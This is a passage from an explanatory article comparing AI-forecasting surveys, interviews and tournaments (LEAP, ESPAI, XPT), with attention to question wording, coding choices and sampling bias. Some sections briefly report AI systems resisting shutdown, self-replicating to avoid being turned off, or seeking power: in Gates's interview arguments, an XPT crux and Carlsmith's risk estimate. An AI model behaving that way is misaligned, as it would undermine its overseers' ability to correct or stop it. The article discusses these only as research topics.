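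### Predicting the panel's vote

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run through 2028, so the Forecasting Research Institute can survey the same people again and score their earlier forecasts. The panel started with 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every time, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarizes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

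Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.7 million words of these explanations from the first three waves.

Most LEAP questions resolve on something measurable, such as the share of US electricity that AI uses. But people may disagree about how fast AI has progressed overall, even afterwards. For one question about this, the institute wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one at that time as the best match for what had happened. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and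 independently develops cures for cancer.

On average, the experts predicted that "rapid" would get 23% of the votes and "slow" 28%, which leaves about half for "moderate". The first version of the white paper reported that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. That wording describes the probability of an outcome in 2030, but the experts had predicted a share of votes.

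To see the difference, let p be a panelist's probability that progress will in fact be rapid. Let a be the share of the panel she expects to vote "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to vote "rapid" if it isn't. Her expected vote share is

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Three invented panelists all arrive at 23%:

| Panelist | Probability of rapid progress (p) | Share voting "rapid" if it is (a) | Share voting "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Expected vote share (s) |
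|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| Ben | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Carla | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only Ben's answer equals his probability of rapid progress, because he expects the panel to be unanimous and correct whether or not it happens. Anna thinks rapid progress is unlikely but expects some of her colleagues to say it happened even if it doesn't. Carla thinks it is fairly likely but expects half of the panel to say it didn't happen even if it does. An analyst who knew a and b could calculate the probability as p = (s − b) / (a − b), but LEAP didn't ask for them.

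Anna's best answer also depends on the scoring rule, even if her beliefs stay the same. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so she should answer 23%, her expected share. If LEAP used absolute error instead, she should answer 15%, since she thinks that share is 90% likely.

### The correction and what remained

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, explains it in detail. Panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid". The body of the white paper described the result as the probability of rapid progress, and a footnote described it as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". Titotal argues that if LEAP's own team could confuse these three quantities, many respondents probably did too. The question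 was three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder at the end of what the number should represent. At least one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread it.

The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". But nobody can tell which respondents predicted the panel's votes and which gave their own probability. The original description was accurate for those who gave their own probability.

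For respondents who followed the instructions, the size of the error depends on how much they trust the panel. If they expect 10% of panelists to vote wrongly whatever the outcome, a predicted share of 23% corresponds to a probability of about 16%. If they expect 20% to vote wrongly, it corresponds to 5%. These figures simplify the vote to a choice between "rapid" and "not rapid", but they show that the original wording could have overstated the experts' expectations by a little or a lot.

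Karger and his colleagues defended the design, saying they wanted an outcome they could score and trusted the panel's judgment more than any single expert's. Karger argued that someone who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still give a useful prediction of what his peers will say. titotal replied that a single question can't separate a respondent's view of AI from his view of his peers. A 50% answer could come from someone who gives rapid progress an even chance and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random.

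He proposes asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding questions about the panel, such as what share would agree with the respondent if progress really were rapid. The institute could score answers to the added questions and report answers to the direct question as opinions. This seems clearly better, although it would lengthen an already long question.

Karger also objected that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this but noted that only a handful of the report's 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, so readers were likely to pick out this question.

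Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario included far too much progress for the bottom of the scale, such as household robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option to choose, and the label "slow" may have led them to see such progress as modest. A white paper co-author replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

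### AGI by majority opinion

In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked about the panel's opinion, this time on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Respondents were asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year they expected this to happen if it did. The first answer is a real probability, but of a majority holding this opinion rather than of AGI existing.

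The median expert gave the event an 80% probability. Assuming it happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date, assuming it happens, was 2047.

The institute's headline combined these into "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to read as an even chance by 2050. But the 50% applies only to the futures in which the panel does come to agree. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chance:

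| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts the overall 50% point at around 2057. These figures are approximate, because the product of two medians is generally not the median of the individual products. Still, dropping the condition makes the headline date about seven years later. The first step also lets doubters answer "never", which they can't do in the ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form.

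The definition requires AGI to be a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote to the institute's post gives the standard to beat as "top human performance," which sounds harder, so anyone who relies on the footnote will attach the forecasts to a different milestone.

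In other ways LEAP's AGI is easier to reach than the ESPAI's HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than human workers. Yet in the 2024 ESPAI the 50% point for HLMI was 2042, about fifteen years before the overall 50% point for LEAP's AGI. The surveys had different respondents, so the gap can't be attributed to the definitions alone. But LEAP's wording, like the FAOL questions, draws attention to every occupation, including the slowest to automate. It also adds the time needed for a product to reach the market and for most of the panel to be convinced.

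Respondents had to predict how the panel would vote as well as how the technology would develop. LEAP's current plan ends in 2028, so a vote in 2050 would need a new panel, whose members might be easier or harder to convince than today's. The remaining 20% therefore includes cases where the technology arrives but a majority of the panel never agrees that it has.

### Forecasts with an outcome

Questions that resolve on a published score avoid these problems, but a forecast of a score can differ from a forecast of the ability behind it. In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. The institute's summary called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*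 (2026) that many of them expected an early win for reasons that had little to do with skill: the human baseline dates from 2024, many questions favor whoever has the most data, and developers get repeated attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the doubts it quotes come from LEAP's full report.

The clearest early result is on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the fourth wave, from November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher.

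The experts' forecast of 14% was off by three problems, though it looks like a miss of four years. A reader's comment under the post points out that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the survey took place, the top four models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different ones.

Another forecast began to look too low before its survey closed. In the eighth wave, panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with length measured as the time a human expert needs. The evaluation organization METR publishes this measure, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey ended, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos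 model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median with more than seven months of the year left. This was an interim reading, though, and the expert and superforecaster medians could still turn out to be about right.

Both questions concern the best result so far, which can only rise. A forecast can therefore be proved too low within weeks, but not proved too high until the deadline, so the first errors to appear will be underestimates even if the panel overestimates just as often. The institute also chose these examples for its posts, so they are not a random sample of LEAP's forecasts.

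Other surveys with known outcomes varied in accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the XPT's 38 resolved questions and reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. The survey on 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed was more accurate. Its median forecasts were about right for two AI benchmarks and fairly close for two more. Its one large miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

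## Interviews with AI researchers compared with questionnaires

ESPAI respondents and LEAP panelists type their answers into a web form. Other teams have interviewed AI researchers live, usually for about an hour. Nobody appears to have published a study that tests whether the format changes the answers by asking comparable researchers the same milestone question both ways. Any comparison therefore rests on separate samples of researchers, who were mostly asked different questions as well.

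Robin Hanson's survey raised a similar problem. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* points out that his later dates could come either from asking about past progress or from the survey being small and casual.

### What changes in a live conversation

Field and colleagues defined each key term for participants when it first came up. The central term, ASARA (AI systems for AI R&D automation), meant systems that can contribute meaningfully to the development of frontier AI models. They chose this over a stricter definition, which required that the systems could replace any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company, to avoid leading participants toward one scenario. But two participants who agreed about ASARA could have had very different systems in mind, from a good coding assistant to a fully automated lab.

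An interviewer can clear up a misunderstanding only after noticing it. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with people in the AI safety movement, interviewees interpreted the questions somewhat differently from one another, so they often answered subtly different questions.

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions when someone gives the wrong kind of answer. For *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Under the study's interview guide, interviewers were to press for a single number and reject conditional answers, such as the probability of extinction if nobody does anything about the risk. If someone types a conditional answer into a web form, the analyst can't tell that it is conditional.

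Many of the 24 hesitated over their number, and one would say only that it was above 0.1% and below 50%. A questionnaire that accepted only one number would have hidden that uncertainty. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that giving a probability in a survey is weak evidence that a person treats the outcome as a real possibility. An interviewer can find out whether the person does by asking for the reasoning behind the number.

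Having to give reasons may also change the forecast, because people may prefer one they can defend. McCaslin and colleagues avoided this by asking for the initial probability before discussing reasons.

Interviewees are also less anonymous than questionnaire respondents. AI Impacts knows whom it has emailed, but nobody watches respondents fill in the questionnaire. This could matter for a topic that some researchers find embarrassing. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion (AI systems building ever better AI systems, faster each time) risk being taken for crackpots. Fear of this would make interviewees play down such ideas, but if the interviewer works on AI risk, a wish to please them would make interviewees play the ideas up. Field and colleagues removed names and let participants review their quotes before publication, but the interviewer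 still knew who was speaking.

### The same extinction question in two samples

*Conditional Trees* and the XPT both defined extinction from AI as a fall in world population below 5,000, with AI as a direct or proximate cause. In the XPT, where participants submitted forecasts in writing, the median expert put the probability at 3%. In the *Conditional Trees* interviews, 13 of the 21 experts put it above 10%.

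The samples were too different to conclude that interviews raise people's estimates. McCaslin and colleagues found their experts through their funders, their own networks and referrals from those experts. Thirteen of the 21 worked directly on AI risk, and 13 held senior positions such as professor or director. The team wanted a mix of views but ended up with so few experts who thought the risk was low that it added three superforecasters who did. The XPT experts had also spent weeks reading and arguing before they gave their final forecasts. Any of these differences could account for the gap, and McCaslin's team didn't expect the interviewees to be representative of AI experts.

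### Ninety-seven interviews in early 2022

Vael Gates's interviews match a questionnaire more closely in who took part, though not in what they were asked. In February and March 2022, Gates talked to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, mainly about risks from advanced AI. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports the results. Gates chose 92 of the researchers from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences whose authors AI Impacts surveyed that year, and found the other five through recommendations. The group was not particularly senior. It included 38 PhD students, and the median interviewee had started a PhD six years earlier.

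The timeline question came after a long preamble. In a sample dialogue, Gates describes the decade of progress since the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet, the abilities of GPT-3, and the money and talent going into the field. Gates adds that researchers might still hit a limit and need a new approach, then asks whether and when AI will have the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, including chief executive and scientist. The wording varied between interviews, and Gates acknowledges that the definition was imprecise.

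Interviewees answered in their own words, so Maheen Shermohammed, who carried out the analysis with Gates, had to sort their answers into categories. Some interviewees named several time spans, and nine said at one point that such systems would arrive and at another that they wouldn't. One breakdown grouped anyone who ever gave a very wide range under "wide range" and everyone else under the earliest time span they mentioned.

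| Coded answer | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 19 |
| 50 to 200 years | 24 |
| More than 200 years | 9 |
| Wide range | 20 |
| Won't happen | 21 |
| No usable answer | 4 |

Of the 93 people with a usable answer, 54 expected the systems to take more than 50 years or never to arrive. Even if everyone in the "wide range" row meant less than 50 years, only 39 of the 93 would have expected the systems that soon. In the 2022 ESPAI, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 38 years. At first sight, researchers from the same conferences gave later dates in interviews than on a questionnaire, despite an interview preamble that mostly listed reasons to expect progress.

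But Gates asked about replacing all human jobs, which is closer to the question about FAOL. The 2022 ESPAI forecast for FAOL reached 50% after 142 years, well within the 50-to-200-year row. The question's wording could therefore explain the later dates even if interviewing had no effect. Gates's question also let people answer "never", unlike the ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form, and 21 did. Gates didn't ask for the year with a 50% chance either, so some interviewees may have given a later date by which they felt fairly sure.

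### An interviewer who presents arguments

Gates then presented two arguments for worrying about advanced AI. The first, the alignment problem, is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, about instrumental incentives, is that such systems will have a reason to stop people from shutting them off, because they can't pursue their goals when off. Interviewees said whether they found each argument valid, then discussed it with Gates.

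How many of the interviewed researchers accepted the arguments depends on a coding rule. The analysis counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. By this rule, 55 of 95 people (58%) accepted the alignment argument. However, 58 of the 95 had called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have said both. If a single rejection had counted as rejection instead, at most 37 people (39%) would have accepted it. One person did most of the coding, without blinding, and Gates did not systematically check it. On a questionnaire, respondents resolve such contradictions themselves by choosing an answer.

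Gates also decided during the conversation which questions to ask. To avoid frustrating people who rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never arrive, Gates was less likely to ask them whether they would work on AI alignment. Of the 55 people with an answer, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. If nobody else was interested, the share among all 97 was 13%. The ESPAI avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets each question.

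Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new at work. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people with a recorded answer (41%) said they had changed their mind about something. That percentage is too high for the whole group because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved.

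A lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean agreement, and participants who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report one. Still, if about half of the participants say that a conversation changed their beliefs, the conversation was not a neutral way to measure those beliefs. The timeline answers may have been less affected, because Gates seems to have asked for them before presenting the arguments, but the coders counted statements about timelines from any point in the conversation.

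### Citations and sympathy for the arguments

Interview studies often seek out prominent researchers, so a link between prominence and worry about AI would confound comparisons with questionnaires. Gates's data offer some evidence of such a link. They include each interviewee's h-index, a measure of citation record. Someone with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers each cited at least 20 times. Interviewees who rejected the risk arguments had a lower average h-index than those who accepted both. Interviewees with shorter timelines also tended to have a higher h-index, but *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes this effect as not strong, and the error bars overlap.

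The result on sympathy is also weaker than it sounds. Excluding one outlier above 200, the median h-index was 8 and the highest was 87, so a few heavily cited people could account for a difference in averages. Rank correlations are less sensitive to extreme values because they use only the order of the values. Gates and Shermohammed calculated more than 360 of them between interviewees' backgrounds and attitudes, and listed the 17 with a p-value below .05, none of which involves the h-index. About 18 such correlations would be expected by chance if no background trait were related to any attitude.

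University rank has the smallest p-value in that list. Interviewees at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (Spearman's rho = −0.37, p = .002, 67 people; rho is negative because the best university has rank 1). Gates notes that the p-values are not corrected for multiple comparisons. With more than 360 independent tests, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about half the time.

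Age made little difference in the interviews, while early-career respondents to the 2022 ESPAI seemed somewhat more concerned about AI risk than senior respondents. These patterns are a poor basis for adjusting a comparison between interviews and questionnaires, because the data don't firmly establish whether more prominent researchers are more or less concerned.

### Twenty-five researchers on automating AI research

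Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed, and 25 agreed. They found seven of these through searches for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves), eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and drew on 14 core questions about how AI might speed up AI research, whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, whether companies would keep such systems to themselves, and what could be done about the risks.

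None of the questions asked for a probability or for the date of a defined milestone. Participants could bring up dates on their own, but the results can't be compared with a median from the ESPAI. The team chose to leave such questions out, though interviews can produce numerical estimates. For example, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate from interview research that the pace of AI progress could jump by a factor of two to 20.

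The best-known finding is that 20 of the 25 interviewees identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Many said it would make other risks worse by speeding up AI progress in general. But 16 of the 25 also expressed doubts, on technical grounds, that progress would become explosive, so at least 11 must have held both views. The two views are compatible, because someone can worry a great deal about an outcome they consider unlikely. Without probabilities, however, we can't tell whether these interviewees thought explosive progress had a 5% or a 60% chance of happening.

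Counting views in transcripts also involves more judgment than counting questionnaire answers. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 interviewees expected advanced research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use at AI companies or governments. In the results section, only half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such systems internal, and others thought it would depend on the company or on government. The two counts may rest on slightly different questions. For the categorical results, the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify the transcripts one at a time. The first author developed the other codes alone, so there is no measure of how closely two coders would have agreed.

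Most themes are things that participants happened to mention. Six participants raised the danger that one company or country could use automated research to gain lasting power over the rest. The other 19 might have agreed if asked about it directly, as they would be in a questionnaire.

Press coverage can easily blur this distinction. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) called the interviews a survey and reported that all but two of the 25 experts said automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues wrote that only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. A participant could decline to dismiss that idea without saying it could lead to an intelligence explosion.

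The clearest disagreement was between researchers at frontier AI companies and academics. Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Everyone interviewed from a frontier company reported regular discussions of the subject at work, while several academics had given it little thought.

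Participants offered several explanations. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress fail one after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and where people remember past promises about AI that weren't kept. Some participants pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and skeptics added that companies that need to please investors have reasons to exaggerate.

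Seniority could also play a part. The seven participants at frontier companies and the four who had left them were all research scientists, whereas five of the nine academics were PhD students. The paper illustrates the view that the path is clear by quoting a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and the opposing view by quoting a PhD student who doubted that current language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas. Two quotations are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit a split by career stage as well as one by employer. With only three professors in the sample, the interviews can't separate the effect of seniority from that of employer.

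### Interviews that improve a questionnaire

Teams can also use conversations to prepare a written survey. While drafting the ESPAI, AI Impacts runs think-aloud tests in which people describe how they arrive at their answers. The team can then reword confusing questions before sending the survey to thousands of researchers, who still all get identical wording and have no interviewer to influence them.

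The method has limits for a repeated survey. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost unchanged from round to round to measure trends. If a test respondent has trouble with an old question, the team has to choose between fixing it and keeping the new answers comparable with the old ones. This may be one reason people can still misread the FAOL question as being about adoption.

McCaslin and colleagues used their 24 interviews to find out which questions to include in a survey. After giving a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, each interviewee named events that were at least 10% likely to happen earlier and would change that probability a lot. The interviewee then gave a new probability, assuming the event had happened. The default dates were 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these didn't suit people who expected rapid progress, so the team began letting interviewees choose their own. The team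 wrote 75 forecasting questions from these interviews.

To judge the questions, the team calculated each one's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their view. If U is extinction from AI and c is the event in the question, then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 10% and the event at 20%, and would move to 30% if it happened and to 5% if it didn't. The value of information is then about 0.044. Knowing for certain whether extinction will occur would be worth about 0.325 to her, so the question provides almost 14% of the maximum.

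Eight superforecasters rated how informative 13 of the interview-based questions and ten popular questions from forecasting websites were. The best interview-based question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, averaged 6.3% of the maximum score, compared with 0.28% for the best website question. Nine of the 13 interview-based questions scored higher than all ten website questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview-based ones were nine times as informative on average (p = .025).

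This comparison is somewhat biased toward the interviews. The team chose the 13 questions partly from quick ratings that the same eight superforecasters had already given all 75, but it chose the website questions for their popularity. However, the 13 included two that the team had drawn at random from the lower-rated half. One of these still beat eight of the ten website questions and the other beat three, so the selection doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage.

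The interviews also had weaknesses. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, low-probability events, and the team thinks its interview technique may have encouraged this. A few interviewees, mostly older professors, wouldn't stick to the format, which made their ideas hard or impossible to turn into forecasting questions. The final questions may therefore underrepresent the ideas of some of the most senior interviewees.

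### Survey answers against public statements

Researchers also make unprompted predictions in talks, articles and books. AI Impacts compared several surveys with public predictions by similar groups, using a dataset compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The median survey date for human-level AI was roughly a decade later than the median public prediction, with differences ranging from about zero to two decades.

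AI Impacts describes the comparison as rough and did not try to control for most variables. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had also found later dates in surveys than in public statements, but all of their survey data came from 1973, while most of the statements came from recent decades.

Any gap between public statements and survey answers probably arises because people who believe they have something surprising to say are more likely to speak up, whereas a survey also reaches people who would otherwise have kept quiet. AI Impacts concludes that this makes the typical public statement less than a decade too early. That estimate excludes any bias that surveys and public statements share. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are optimistic about AI progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the resulting bias appears to be as large as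 decades. This bias would make both sets of dates too early, so comparing them would not reveal it.

Interviews probably share some of the bias in public statements. Interviewers contact researchers first, but people with strong views may be more willing to spend an hour discussing them. Response rates don't show whether this bias is stronger in interviews than in questionnaires. Field and colleagues interviewed 14% of the people they invited, and 15% of those contacted for the 2023 ESPAI took part, but AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had kept its invitation vague and offered payment for about 15 minutes' work.

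## Weeks of reading and argument

Questionnaires and interviews give researchers little time to think. If people make up their answers on the spot, those answers should change when they have more time to think. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this by having experts and superforecasters argue over the same questions for weeks. Other teams have tried shorter exercises.

Reasoning more deeply can mean at least four things: spending more time on a question, hearing unfamiliar arguments, seeing other people's forecasts, or breaking the question into parts and estimating each one. Other people's forecasts can influence respondents even without reasons.

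Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, which Rose Hadshar cites in a post written with the institute, is an example of breaking a question into parts. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI systems of the relevant kind at a feasible cost. If so, he gave 80% to strong incentives to build and deploy them. He then gave 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than attractive but power-seeking ones, and 65% to some deployed systems seeking power in ways that do enormous damage. Together that makes

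0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%.

The result depends on which parts the forecaster picks. Someone who instead lists four things that must all go right for humanity to avoid disaster, and gives each an 80% chance in turn, gets a 59% chance of disaster.

### How the XPT worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or biological threats. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed a commitment of at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and payment of $2,000 to $10,000. Matt Clancy reports in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. But they had 59 questions to debate, so someone who divided 40 hours evenly would have had about 40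 minutes for each, less than many interviews devote to AI alone.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organizers combined the teams, so that superforecasters and experts worked together and could revise again.
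4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

Participants explained their forecasts in writing at each stage. Their teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners got cash prizes.

Rewarding accuracy was harder. For short-run questions, the institute set aside money to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. A small payment due in 2100 wouldn't motivate anyone, so for long-run questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2022) recommends this method for topics that are hard to score objectively. Participants also gave their own probabilities, without any reward for accuracy, and the published results mainly use these. The XPT thus separated people's own views from their predictions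 about their peers, unlike LEAP's question about rapid progress.

### A smaller gap, mostly on one side

Ezra Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The last two rows are calculated from them.

| | First private forecast | End of tournament |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Difference in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
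| Experts' median as a multiple of superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap shrank by about half when measured in percentage points, but by only about 17% in orders of magnitude. All of the narrowing came from the experts moving toward the superforecasters, who moved slightly further away from the experts.

It isn't clear that argument caused even this much. Karger said the news during those months may have reassured the experts by showing that people were paying more attention to AI safety. The result is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful for people who had spent months talking to each other.

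Many more experts than superforecasters also dropped out, and dropout can move a median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five experts start at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%. If the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6% to 3%. Karger considers dropout a big problem for measuring changes of belief, though he thinks those who left would not have changed their forecasts much. Only 29 AI experts gave a final answer to this question, so a few departures could have moved the median.

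*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) calls the lack of convergence its most puzzling scientific question, since participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other. A later paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025), suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of soon being embarrassed by an outcome. As evidence, it reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

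A simpler explanation is the uneven quality of the debate. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and found some excellent and others childish. In some, an expert would cite the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, and neither would make further progress. In others, someone reminded a teammate of a forgotten fact, and the teammate revised the forecast. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that next time he would ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

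The XPT can't show how discussion affected forecasts of AI milestones, because participants had to answer only a random subset of the 45 shorter-run questions, and too few answered the same ones at both the start and the end. The experts' final forecast for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. For an AI system having written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. The two groups were much closer on these dates than on extinction, but they may have been just as close before the discussion.

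In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which both groups had considered unlikely even after months of work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all resolved questions, participants were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but individually they did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The XPT participants were also chosen for their expertise or forecasting record, so we can't attribute their advantage over the public to effort.

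### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

XPT participants may have had too many subjects to argue about, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration (a joint study by people who disagree) on AI alone. It recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants, who spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and debating online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

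| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. Relative to its own starting forecast, though, each group moved by a fifth in the other's direction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project.

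Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their view of the risk by 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems can replicate on their own and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

Such a finding could make the skeptics ten times as worried and still widen the gap in percentage points. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 20% would rise to 24% after the finding and fall to 16% without it. The gap would then grow from about 20 points to 23 with the finding and shrink to about 16 without it. The average amount a crux should narrow the gap therefore depends on how likely each outcome is, which the two sides also dispute.

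The best crux was expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%. (This is the gap for the median pair of participants, which differs a little from the gap between the two medians.) The institute had hoped for more, but it points out that one question can rarely settle a big disagreement. If such a question existed, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. However, a reader commenting on the institute's post noted that the concerned group began its own summary by saying that survival requires many things to go right, and that the skeptics left this point out when they summarized the group's position. The skeptics may have broken the question into what would have to happen for humanity to die out, while the concerned group broke it into what would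 have to happen for humanity to survive.

Both groups thought it likely that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics expected limited physical abilities, or a long tail of tasks that still need people, to hold AI back. Karger also suspected that the two groups pictured different systems when they read the definition.

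These results may not hold for AI researchers. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the XPT, where their estimates had stayed very low through months of argument. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants, all domain experts, as people who could argue the worried side. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Two machine learning researchers who disagree about a milestone might share more technical knowledge and differ less in how they judge evidence.

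Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not. That seems fair for these 22 people. However, the group that worked less than half as many hours changed its forecasts by many more percentage points, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of an extra hour.

### Three anonymous rounds

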